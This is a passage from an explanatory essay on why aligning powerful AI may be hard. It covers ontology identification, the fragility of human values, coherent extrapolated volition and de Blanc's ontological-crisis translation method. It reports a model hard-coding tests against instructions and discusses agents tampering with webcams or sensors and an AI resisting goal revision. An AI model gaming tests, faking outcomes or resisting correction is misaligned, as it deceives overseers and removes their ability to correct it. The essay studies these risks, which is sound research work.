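# Why ontology identification and value specification may make AI alignment hard, and whether brain emulation offers a way round

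## Why might a powerful AI be hard to aim at human values?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be for systems much more capable than humans. One argument that it will be hard is that such a system may represent the world differently from the way people do. People hold their values in terms of friends, homes, pain and fairness, while a powerful AI may predict events better with different concepts. Somebody would then have to work out what in the AI's concepts corresponds to the things people care about, and nobody has a general method for doing that.

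Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out this argument in *A case for AI alignment being difficult* (2023). She distills, in her own terms, a view she took mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and to a lesser extent from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, but she does not claim to reproduce either man's position. Where the facts are uncertain, she picks one assumption and follows it to have something definite to examine. She thinks that even if alignment turns out to be easy, a clear model of why it might be hard would help designers find the weak points in the argument for difficulty and build around them.

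### Utility, world models and ontologies

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, it needs probabilities as well. The expected utility of an action *a* is a sum over every state *s* the world might be in:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(the outcome of *a* in *s*)

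Under expected utility theory, as the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents it, an agent should choose an action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with someone planning a long walk and deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 30 percent. A dry walk with free hands scores 10, staying dry under the umbrella in the rain scores 8, carrying the umbrella when it doesn't rain scores 7, and getting soaked scores 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.3, and leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so the walker should take it.

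The walker's 30 percent comes from a world model, the internal representation an agent uses to predict what will happen. This one might include the look of the clouds, the season, and the lack of shelter on the path. An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations from which an agent builds its world model. Taylor's later essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) compares an ontology to a database schema, which fixes a database's tables and columns before anyone enters data. A household account book with columns for rent, food and travel has nowhere to record whether a meal was any good. One agent may also use several ontologies for the same object. Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification* gives the example of an engineer who pictures an airplane as having wings for aerodynamic questions and as a mass of atoms for chemical ones.

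A latent variable is a part of a world model that explains observations but is not itself observed. For example, when a friend answers in single words and goes home early, we infer unhappiness from the behaviour we see. Much of what people value is latent in this sense, which is one reason designers cannot simply define an AI's goal as a sensor reading.

### Taylor's argument, step by step

1. **Human brains contain one or more approximate utility maximisers.** Taylor assumes this. She thinks it incoherent to talk of aligning an AI with human values without at least a preliminary account of what those values are, and this is the account she adopts. She leaves open whether a brain has one utility function or several.

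2. **What people want depends partly on their evolutionary history.** This too is an assumption, and Taylor acknowledges that others dispute it. Her preferred example of a basic human value is the avoidance of pain. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel pain but do not mind it, so the minding seems to be something a brain can lack.

3. **Hard, long-term problems favour AIs that plan towards consequences.** Taylor argues for this step and is fairly confident of it. People judge many solutions by their results: a repair to a sink counts as a repair only if the sink works afterwards. Planning also helps where the solution itself has nothing to do with results in the world, since a mathematician looking for a proof must still judge which lines of thought are likely to pay off. She grants that some problems, such as multiplying large numbers, need no planning of this kind.

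4. **Such an AI will not share human wants by default.** If human wants owe something to human evolution, an AI with a different origin has no obvious reason to arrive at them. That much follows from the assumption about evolution. Taylor calls it speculative, however, that an AI built for abstract problems would come to care about the real world at all. Her thought is that the AI could infer a good deal about the world from its training data, and that a general-purpose planner might be easier for a training process to find than a planner confined to its task. Where people want results in the real world she needs less speculation. A sufficiently capable system that ran a paperclip factory for maximum output would, she argues, end up destroying human habitat.

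5. **To make the AI optimise a human's utility function, someone must translate that function into the AI's own world model.** Taylor argues for this on two grounds. People are sometimes wrong about which concepts predict well, and an AI with a different architecture would use different concepts in any case. Many wants are also indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Alice wants food in her own stomach, and Bob can serve that want only by feeding Alice, which is a different act from feeding himself.

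6. **No theory of that translation exists.** This is Taylor's judgement of the state of research. Physics has exact rules for converting a position or a velocity from one observer's frame of reference to another's. She thinks alignment would need something similar for meanings, covering phrases such as "the food in my stomach" or "what I find beautiful", and she expects it to be hard to work out.

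Taylor also defines the alignment of an AI's utility function U as V(*w**), where *w** is the world that U ranks highest and V measures how desirable a world is by human values. Because only the top-ranked world counts, a function that matches human judgement across nearly all ordinary situations can still score very badly if it ranks a bad world highest. The definition matters much less for an AI too weak to get anywhere near *w**.

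The inference that an AI with a different origin would want different things relies on a broader claim, stated in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The supporting thought experiment is that aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many paperclips, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. This is persuasive, but it shows only that such a mind could exist, not how likely a particular training process is to produce one. Taylor addresses this gap in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, arguing that greater intelligence does tend to change an agent's values, but does not bring all agents to the same ones. On that view, an AI would still not drift towards human values just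 by becoming more intelligent.

The assumption about evolution looks easier to challenge. If human wants come mostly from upbringing and culture, an AI that learned from the written record of that culture would be shaped by the same source, so there would be less reason to expect its wants to be alien. Taylor replies that an advanced AI would quickly move away from human culture, partly because it would find human concepts inefficient and replace them. That may be right, but it is a prediction about systems nobody has built.

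By 2024 Taylor doubted her own first assumption, that brains divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds values. The part that seems to hold values may also contain a lot of factual learning, and people change what they act on by talking and reflecting. She even suggests that human values, in the sense an alignment project needs, may not exist or may not apply to the universe as physics describes it.

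She also shows mathematically that the division is hard to pin down even for an ideal maximiser. A second walker might give rain twice the relative weight that the first does, but care half as much about anything that happens in the rain. The chance of rain becomes 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46 percent, and the two rainy outcomes now score 4 and 0. The expected utilities are about 5.6 with the umbrella and 5.4 without, which are the first walker's figures divided by 1.3. Dividing every option by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the two walkers choose alike whatever the options are. Someone who watched them pack could not tell which walker feared rain more and which merely expected it more. People may still have utility functions, but their choices alone will not reveal which ones, so an AI meant to optimise "the human utility function" would need further evidence, perhaps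 about how the brain computes.

Taylor did not think her argument described the AI systems of the time. Developers trained large language models mainly to predict the next piece of a text, which discourages sacrificing accuracy now to make later predictions easier. She thought such models had primitive agency at best, and that learning from human writing might keep their concepts closer to ours. Her reassurance applies to systems with short-term goals and fairly short-term training in environments that are easy to simulate. It weakens the more developers train AI on long tasks in the real world.

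She also does not claim that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, but he too denies that anything about the problem is impossible in principle. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

### Representing values, picking them out and acting on them

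People debating this argument often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the AI can represent human values, whether we can identify that representation, and whether the AI will act on it.

An AI represents human values if part of its world model tracks them well enough to predict things like which outcomes people would welcome and which would appal them. Taylor's argument does not assume that an AI would fail to do this. One reader objected that any serious AI would understand that different people want food in different stomachs. Taylor replied that her worry was about specifying the goal, and that a module in the AI that "knows" the answer would not solve that problem.

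The designers have to find the part of the AI's model that represents what people value, and tie the goal to that part. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty in *Ontology identification* with an idealised agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what its webcam shows. The program it settles on might contain a model of the surroundings that is accurate down to the atom. The designers would still have no general rule for finding anything in that model, even something as precisely defined as the amount of diamond nearby, let alone something with as much hidden detail as human values.

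Taylor argues that an AI cannot simply be trained to say what people value, because trainers would have nothing to check its answers against. They can look at the dishes to see whether an AI washed them without breaking any. But values, as she defines them, are states of mind, and what people say about their values depends partly on what their society rewards them for saying. The objection is much weaker for anyone who defines human values as people's considered statements, and much of the disagreement about alignment depends on which definition people choose.

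An AI may also understand human values without acting on them, just as a con artist may understand a victim's hopes in detail and use that understanding only to take the victim's money. A contributor to the online discussion *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard* gives a reason to expect this in machines. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because an AI that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about other subjects too, and its errors will show. Wrong preferences bring no such penalty, because an AI indifferent to human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics. Training for competence therefore tends to correct an AI's beliefs but may leave its preferences unchanged.

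Taylor considers good behaviour weak evidence on this point. If an AI's survival depends on solving the problems people set it, then solving them serves almost any long-term goal it might have. She qualifies this for present training methods, which adjust a model's internal workings towards the task rather than only selecting whichever model happens to perform. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, may offer a small example of the gap between understanding instructions and following them. A commenter in the forum discussion *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* says Anthropic's own documentation shows the model cheating on 35 percent of impossible programming tasks, although the prompt told it not to hard-code the tests and to report any task that could not be done. A failure to understand plain English is an unlikely explanation, but a trained habit of passing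 tests could produce the same result even if the model had no aims of its own.

The translation that Taylor says is missing is part of the problem of picking out human values. If an AI predicted human moral judgements flawlessly, that would answer the question about representation but leave the other two open. Designers might also try to avoid the need for a translation by building an AI that accepts correction and shutdown (corrigibility), though Taylor expects that property to be hard to specify as well.

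Brain emulation is a possible alternative because a faithful computer model of a particular person's brain would already have that person's wants, expressed in that person's concepts. If such a model could be built and made more capable without losing those wants, nobody would have to translate them into an unfamiliar ontology.

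## Why not write down what people value?

Before anyone can translate human values into an AI's concepts, they need some account of what those values are. Yudkowsky has long argued that trying to write one down would go badly. He thinks human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures them, and fragile, meaning that a description with one part missing could lead to a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it.

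Yudkowsky thinks human values are both complex and, in places, fragile. They take a long description, and some small errors in it would make the whole description useless. Complex things aren't always fragile. A telephone directory is long, but one wrong digit spoils only one entry. Simple things can also be fragile, as with the combination of a safe, which is short but doesn't work if any digit is wrong.

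### The burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) argues that human values are complex, using an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair wants to use the pump to save his elderly mother from a burning building. The pump does not take instructions in English, so he uses a photograph to pick her out on its scanner and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly moving her further from the centre as specified.

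Forbidding explosions does not fix the wish, because she may then fall from a window and break her neck. Each patch rules out one disaster that somebody has thought of. The pump also has an emergency button for regretted wishes, and its makers set the pump to avoid any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button.

The son in Yudkowsky's story wanted his mother alive, but he also cared about her health and her state of mind, and he would have accepted the death of the family dog to save her but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky accepts that some finite description would reproduce all such judgements, but he thinks it would be long, and that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a 2024 note, he objected to readers who took the story as a claim that AI would fail to understand human values. He meant it to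 show how much information an AI's goal would have to contain, so what language models know about values does not refute his point.

The result also depends on how strongly the pump optimises. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters would carry the mother out in one future in ten, and an explosion would throw her out in one in a million. A pump that only required her to be outside would make rescue by firefighters 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the pump gives futures where she ends up farther away more than 100,000 times as much weight. A crude goal may therefore be fairly safe under weak optimisation but become deadly as the optimisation gets stronger.

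### Leaving out boredom

Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing repeatedly. It might find the best experience available and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether that is possible.

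Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent agent would not necessarily get bored, because the usefulness of trying new things justifies only a limited amount of novelty. An efficient agent explores until further searching is not worth the effort, and then repeats the best option it has found. People, however, want a steady supply of new things for their own sake, which he attributes to the particular way humans evolved.

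He claims only that losing certain values would ruin the future, though the title suggests that losing any value would. *In Praise of Boredom*, a post from the same month, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list. He adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just those few qualities, humans might want to be friends with it. This seems to conflict with his insistence that a good future needs detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals. If a few broad values could make an alien civilisation worth befriending, much of the detail may be unnecessary.

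### What an omission costs

Suppose people care about two things, *a* and *b*, and have 100 units of some resource to divide between them. Their true utility is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The best division is an even one, which scores √50 + √50, or about 14.1. A designer now gives an AI the goal of increasing *a* and forgets to mention *b*. If *a* starts at 20, the AI passes through the following points:

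| *a* | *b* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Pursuing the incomplete goal benefits people for the first 30 units, and an AI too weak to go further would look well aligned. By *a* = 80, that benefit is gone. The last unit adds only 0.05 to the value people get from *a* and takes away a full point of the value they get from *b*, but the stated goal gives the AI no reason to stop.

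The final score is still 71 percent of the best possible, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe. If true utility were √*a* × √*b* instead, the even split would score 50 and the AI's choice would score zero. Consciousness seems more like a factor in a product than an item in a sum, since it is hard to see what would make up for its complete absence. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) also considers value as a product of factors when arguing that eutopia, an extremely good future, is fragile. How many human values combine this way is a moral question that the arithmetic can't settle.

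In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about incomplete goals. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for scarce resources, and each has a minimum level. A robot receives a goal that includes only some of the attributes and pursues it without end.

If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and putting the freed resources into something the goal mentions, so it would not have settled. This happens to *b* in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this alone does not make the outcome bad, because life at the floor might be tolerable.

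To guarantee an arbitrarily bad outcome they need two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure this if they eventually shrink to nothing, provided that the attributes' benefits and costs simply add up and that more of an attribute never becomes almost free.
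- At least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor.

The robot then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, no matter which attributes the designer included in its goal. Without compactness, this outcome is not guaranteed for at least some incomplete goals.

The loss in the numerical case is limited because *b* cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that *b* measures well-being and can be negative, and that each unit below zero lowers people's utility by one point. The AI could then raise *a* to 200 by driving *b* down to −100, and the true score would be about −86. With *b* at −1,000, the true score would be about −967.

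The theorem assumes that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who can revise it at regular intervals, naming whichever attributes matter most at the time. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the AI changes the world slowly enough and gives up unmentioned attributes only to gain mentioned ones. In the numerical case, the designer would step in at *a* = 50. An AI that resisted revision would remove that protection.

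### Is value really that fragile?

Taylor rejects fragility as Yudkowsky states it. She expects human values to overlap, much as trained neural networks have enough redundancy to keep working after losing some neurons. She also thinks boredom is a poor example of a basic value because it serves other values. If so, an AI with those other values might seek variety even without boredom.

Overlap between values greatly changes the numerical example. Suppose every four units of *a* also supply one unit of whatever people wanted from *b*, so that true utility is √*a* + √(*b* + *a*/4). Putting everything into *a* now scores 15.0, and the best possible division scores only 15.3. Omitting *b* therefore loses 2 percent of the achievable utility, compared with 29 percent before. However, an AI that maximises *a* would give up the overlap if it found a way to make slightly more *a* without it, and true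 utility would drop back to about 10. Similarly, getting someone out of a burning building usually keeps her alive, but a device that searches possible futures for ones in which she is outside may select one in which she dies. Taylor's point therefore weakens the claim that a single omission is fatal, but it is less reassuring about an AI powerful enough to satisfy one value without the others that usually accompany it.

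Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, questions how complex and fragile value is. She observes that the usual examples of this fragility leave out a value entirely, like a description of a face that omits the nostrils. Machine learning produces much better faces than handwritten rules, and usually makes different kinds of errors. She expects an account of human flourishing learned from people's behaviour or another source to be imperfect but much more accurate than a handwritten one.

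Her objection is strong if the learned account includes *b* but gives it the wrong weight. An AI that maximised √*a* + ½√*b* would choose *a* = 80 and *b* = 20, and its true score of 13.4 would be 95 percent of the maximum. Even when true utility is the product √*a* × √*b*, an AI that gave *b* half its proper exponent would lose only 6 percent, whereas leaving *b* out reduced utility to zero.

The AI does badly if the learned account mistakes something easier to make for *b*. Suppose the AI can also make *c*, which looks just like *b* in the training data but takes half the resources to make and is worthless. The AI would maximise √*a* + √(*b* + 2*c*). It would spend a third of the resources on *a* and the rest on *c*, and achieve a true score of 5.8. People would have been better off if the designer had forgotten *b*. Yudkowsky's example of a mind that enjoys the feeling of discovery without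 discovering anything involves the same mistake. So Grace is right that learned errors differ from handwritten omissions, but learned errors are not always milder.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a more general reason to doubt that learning is enough. Their argument covers any fixed goal that scores only outcomes, whether written by hand or learned from human choices. They argue that a very capable AI can maximise such a goal without catastrophe only if the goal contains a minimum amount of information about people's true preferences. This minimum is a quantity that grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes the goal must identify. The goal must identify many because any particular one will probably be unattainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software,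 they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

This minimum depends heavily on the numbers one puts in. In the simplest version of their model, if one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the AI must reach a safe outcome at least half the time, the formula requires about four million bits, or half a megabyte. A collection of human judgements can easily be larger than that. Their main theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human values are not like that, since anyone who objects to his mother breaking her neck in a fire will also object to her breaking it elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues consider an AI that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that this would help little, because when one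 outcome is unattainable, similar ones tend to be too, but they leave the richer kinds of generalisation that Grace's optimism relies on to future work.

Grace also thinks the fragility argument assumes that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first goal for ever. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its goals faster than its influence grows. She notes that companies and political processes already pursue aims that only partly match most people's, while laws and social pressure restrain them. The result on regularly revised goals supports her view, as long as the AI accepts the revisions.

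### Telling the AI how to find out

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed specifying values indirectly, by telling an AI how to work out what people value instead of giving it a list. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this would help him more by handing him box B. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, so it is to take box B even though he decided to take box A.

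The full proposal applies this to everybody. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would choose if they were better informed, thought more quickly, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had done more of their growing up together. It would then look for desires that converge across humanity and use them to shape its goal. The attraction is that nobody has to remember to mention boredom, because the idealised people would object to an endlessly repeated experience.

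Designers would still have to specify whose wishes count, how to idealise the people who hold them, and what to do about desires that never converge. Fred's case is easy because he is wrong only about where the diamond is. It is much harder to say what would make someone wiser. One adviser might prescribe philosophy and another church, and the same person could end up wanting different things depending on whose advice they followed.

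In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that there is no neutral rule for settling conflicts between values. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. People might try to agree on how to settle these conflicts, but their preferences about that are values too, so the disagreement returns and only an arbitrary choice can end it. If Berlin is right, extrapolation could not settle every moral question, but its result might still be useful. People face the same conflicts and often act tolerably well, and Spizzirri grants that specified values can have great practical worth.

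Fred's friend also has an advantage over an AI because he already shares Fred's concepts of boxes, diamonds and people. An AI with a different ontology would have to find people in its own world model before it could predict what they would want, and the designers would have to tell it what to look for. Christiano's related proposal, to define a goal by what an emulated person would conclude, is partly an attempt to specify that person precisely.

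## What happens to a goal when the AI's picture of the world changes?

An AI that starts with its designers' concepts may not keep them, because the more it learns, the more likely it is to replace the concepts used to define its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its model, so it can no longer work out how well it is doing. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. To resolve it, the agent has to re-attach its utility function to the right things in the new model, which Yudkowsky calls utility rebinding.

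Physicists know how to define temperature in quantum terms, so designers could resolve this crisis by hand. They can't do that for discoveries nobody has made yet, so the AI would need a general procedure for translating a goal from one model to another.

### The diamond maximiser

Human values are too complicated to make a clean test case, so Yudkowsky uses diamond. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, he asks how to write a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. He defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with four other carbon atoms. Nobody has to weigh diamond against anything else or decide what it is for. To exclude other problems, he assumes the agent has unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the world it acts on, and no rivals like itself.

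Yudkowsky expects two obstacles:

- **Unknown substrate.** The designers may not know what the world ultimately consists of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but something else may lie beneath quarks.
- **Unknown representation.** The designers may know exactly what a diamond is and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. They would be like someone who receives a perfect weather simulation as billions of unlabelled numbers and has to work out where it is raining.

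A complete theory of physics would deal with an unknown substrate, but it would not help anyone read the agent's model.

### An agent with nowhere to look

Yudkowsky's agent with the webcam, described earlier, is the worst case of an unknown representation. That agent is AIXI, an idealised design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. A more limited version, AIXI-tl, restricts its explanations to programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.

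The designers understand such a program's output, because it has to match the bits from the webcam. They have no such check on anything inside the program. Two programs might predict the view of a diamond ring equally well, one by tracking atoms and the other by manipulating compressed images. A rule for counting carbon atoms in the first program would not work on the second, which doesn't represent atoms.

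Yudkowsky gives a more extreme case. The program that predicts best might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, and then induce that civilisation to predict the webcam's output. A diamond counter would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond. Even then, it could count the diamond in the world outside the simulation only if the civilisation had already worked out how much there was.

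The designers could reward the agent for what the webcam shows instead of defining its goal in terms of its model of the world. This avoids an ontological crisis, since the agent's sensors stay the same whatever it comes to believe about physics. But an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can build a device that takes over the webcam and displays them. De Blanc rejects goals of this kind for the same reason. A designer wants some change in the world, but the agent may find it easier to manipulate the reward signal that stands in for that change.

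### Fixing the language in advance

Designers could instead decide beforehand how the agent must describe the world. Yudkowsky imagines people who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who build an agent he calls AIXI-atomic. All its hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. In the agent's code, the number 6 marks a carbon atom, and each atom has a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The program measures diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

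Classical physics can't explain some things people could observe even in 1900, so he lets the designers patch their simulation until it reproduces everything they have seen. He also gives them a rule for turning simulated light into webcam data. The agent can then predict what it will see and count the diamonds in any future it considers, so the designers don't face the problem of an unknown representation.

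The agent goes wrong when it sees the results of quantum experiments. A physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis in which that is true. The simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent therefore believes that the computer is in the real world, and tries to make diamonds there. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know how it would behave, but there is no reason to expect it to fill our universe with diamond.

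It is natural to blame the agent's beliefs for this, but the same behaviour could come from its values. Suppose a second agent accepts quantum physics but gives every quantum universe the same utility, *c*, however much diamond is in it. For any action *a*, its expected utility is:

EU(*a*) = P(quantum) × *c* + the sum of P(*s*) × U(the outcome of *a* in *s*) over the atomic universes *s*

The first term is the same for every action, so it never affects the agent's choice. Even if the agent is 99.9 percent sure that it lives in a quantum universe, it will pass up a mountain of diamond there for a slightly better chance of one extra gram in an atomic universe. Its choices match those of an agent that gives quantum universes no probability. Taylor's two walkers illustrated the same ambiguity, where different mixtures of belief and desire lead to identical choices.

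Designers today know about quantum mechanics and would not make this mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and Yudkowsky thinks it unwise to rely entirely on there being nothing more to discover. He also expects trouble well before an AI discovers new physics, because a practical AI wouldn't model most objects atom by atom and might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

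AIXI-tl can describe any computable universe, but its designers can't find the diamonds in its descriptions. Finding them is easy in AIXI-atomic, which can only describe universes unlike ours. As a compromise, Yudkowsky suggests a language that can express any explanation of the agent's observations but has a structure people know how to search. One candidate is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as a set of variables and records how each depends on the others from one moment to the next. Designers could search the model for anything that fits a description of diamond, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. This would fail if the best network simulated some other program, because designers would again have to find the diamonds inside that program.

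The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it was unsure what counts as diamond. But it would have to identify the programmers in its model of the world, and if its concept of a programmer also depended on carbon atoms, it might lose track of them when that model changed.

### A corridor that is longer than expected

The Arbital page goes too far in saying that nobody has even a candidate formula for utility rebinding, because de Blanc had already proposed one for very simple worlds. His method compares the old model with the new one to work out which states in each play the same role.

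In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, but it can't tell the squares in between apart. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function U gives that square 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

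De Blanc writes each model as a set of matrices. Each action has a matrix T, which gives the probability of moving from any square to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation on each square. He then looks for a translation φ that maps each square of the five-square model to a probability distribution over the four old squares. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the squares' labels. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should match them almost exactly.

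He also needs a translation in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of translations should let either model stand in for the other. To predict a move in the new corridor, the agent can translate its position into the old model, make the move there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold when the models change places. Translating a square should also leave the agent's expected observations roughly unchanged. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible, where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models and *x* is an action:

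Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula displayed in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which makes the sizes incompatible. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. Because nothing in the corridor is random, the penalty is simply −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the translated prediction gives to what really happens. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

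De Blanc searched for the best translations by starting from random numbers and repeatedly making small improvements. The search sometimes got stuck at solutions that no small change could improve, so he ran it ten times and published the best result. The columns of the table are squares in the new model, and each entry is the probability that φ assigns to an old square:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
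|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new ends match the old ends, and the squares next to them match their old counterparts. The middle square has no counterpart, so φ splits it almost equally between the two old squares that were not ends.

Suppose the agent is at the right end of the new corridor and tries to move right. Both models predict that it will stay put, so there is no penalty. If it moves left, the new model puts it on square 4. The old model puts it on old square 3, which φ⁻¹ translates into new square 4 with probability 0.715, for a penalty of about 0.34. The penalty rises to about 1.02 when the agent moves right from the middle square. The new model again puts it on square 4, but the translated prediction gives this a probability of only 0.36 and gives the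 right end about 0.50, because the old corridor is too short. No translation can remove all such errors, since the corridors differ in length.

The agent can now evaluate its new squares by translating each one into the old model and averaging the old utilities. De Blanc writes this utility function as U∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then U". It assigns 1 to the right end of the five-square corridor and 0 to every other square. That agrees with common sense, though de Blanc allows that someone might conceivably prefer the square one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected.

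This is a small version of the translation that Taylor says is missing. The four-square corridor could stand for a person's model and the five-square corridor for an AI's. De Blanc's example is much easier than the real case because both models are written out in full, and nobody has a person's world model in that form. He calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change, and it doesn't cover worlds that vary continuously.

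### A translation that answers an open question

The right end is an unusually convenient goal because each corridor has exactly one right end. Suppose the agent's original goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. Applying the published φ gives the five new squares values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent now prefers the fourth square and values the middle one about half as much. It would leave the middle square for a 50 percent chance of reaching the fourth and a 50 percent chance of ending up on a worthless square.

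That may or may not be what the designer wanted. In the old corridor, the third square was one step from the right end, two steps from the left end, and two-thirds of the way along. If the designer wanted the agent next to a door at the right end, it should go to the fourth square of the new corridor. If the designer wanted it exactly two steps from a charger at the left end, it should go to the middle square. The point two-thirds of the way along now falls between those two squares. The designer never had to say which description mattered, because all three fit the same square in the four-square corridor. De Blanc's criterion chooses among them by comparing how the agent moves and what it sees, neither of which depends on doors or chargers.

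The method also gives an answer when there may be no correct one. In a philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) considers an AI whose goal is to find someone's sister and which then learns that the person has no sister. A sensible assistant would report this. De Blanc's φ instead assigns each new state to some mixture of old ones, so every state receives a value and the agent carries on.

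A more dangerous error arises when two situations look alike. Suppose the new world also contains a booth with a screen that shows the agent the views it would have in the corridor and responds to its moves. The old model has no booth, so φ must match each state of the booth to some square, and the square shown on the screen fits best. An agent in the booth would then assign full value to a picture of the right end. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, point out that the criterion leads to this mistake even when the old model can represent tampering. If someone has altered the sensors so that one state of the world looks like another, the criterion favours matching the first state to the second, because that reproduces the old model's predictions exactly.

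They add that this would probably not surprise de Blanc, who never claimed that his method would work in the worst case. But it matters a great deal for an AI that searches for the highest-scoring outcome, since a convincing picture of an outcome may be easier to produce than the outcome itself.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

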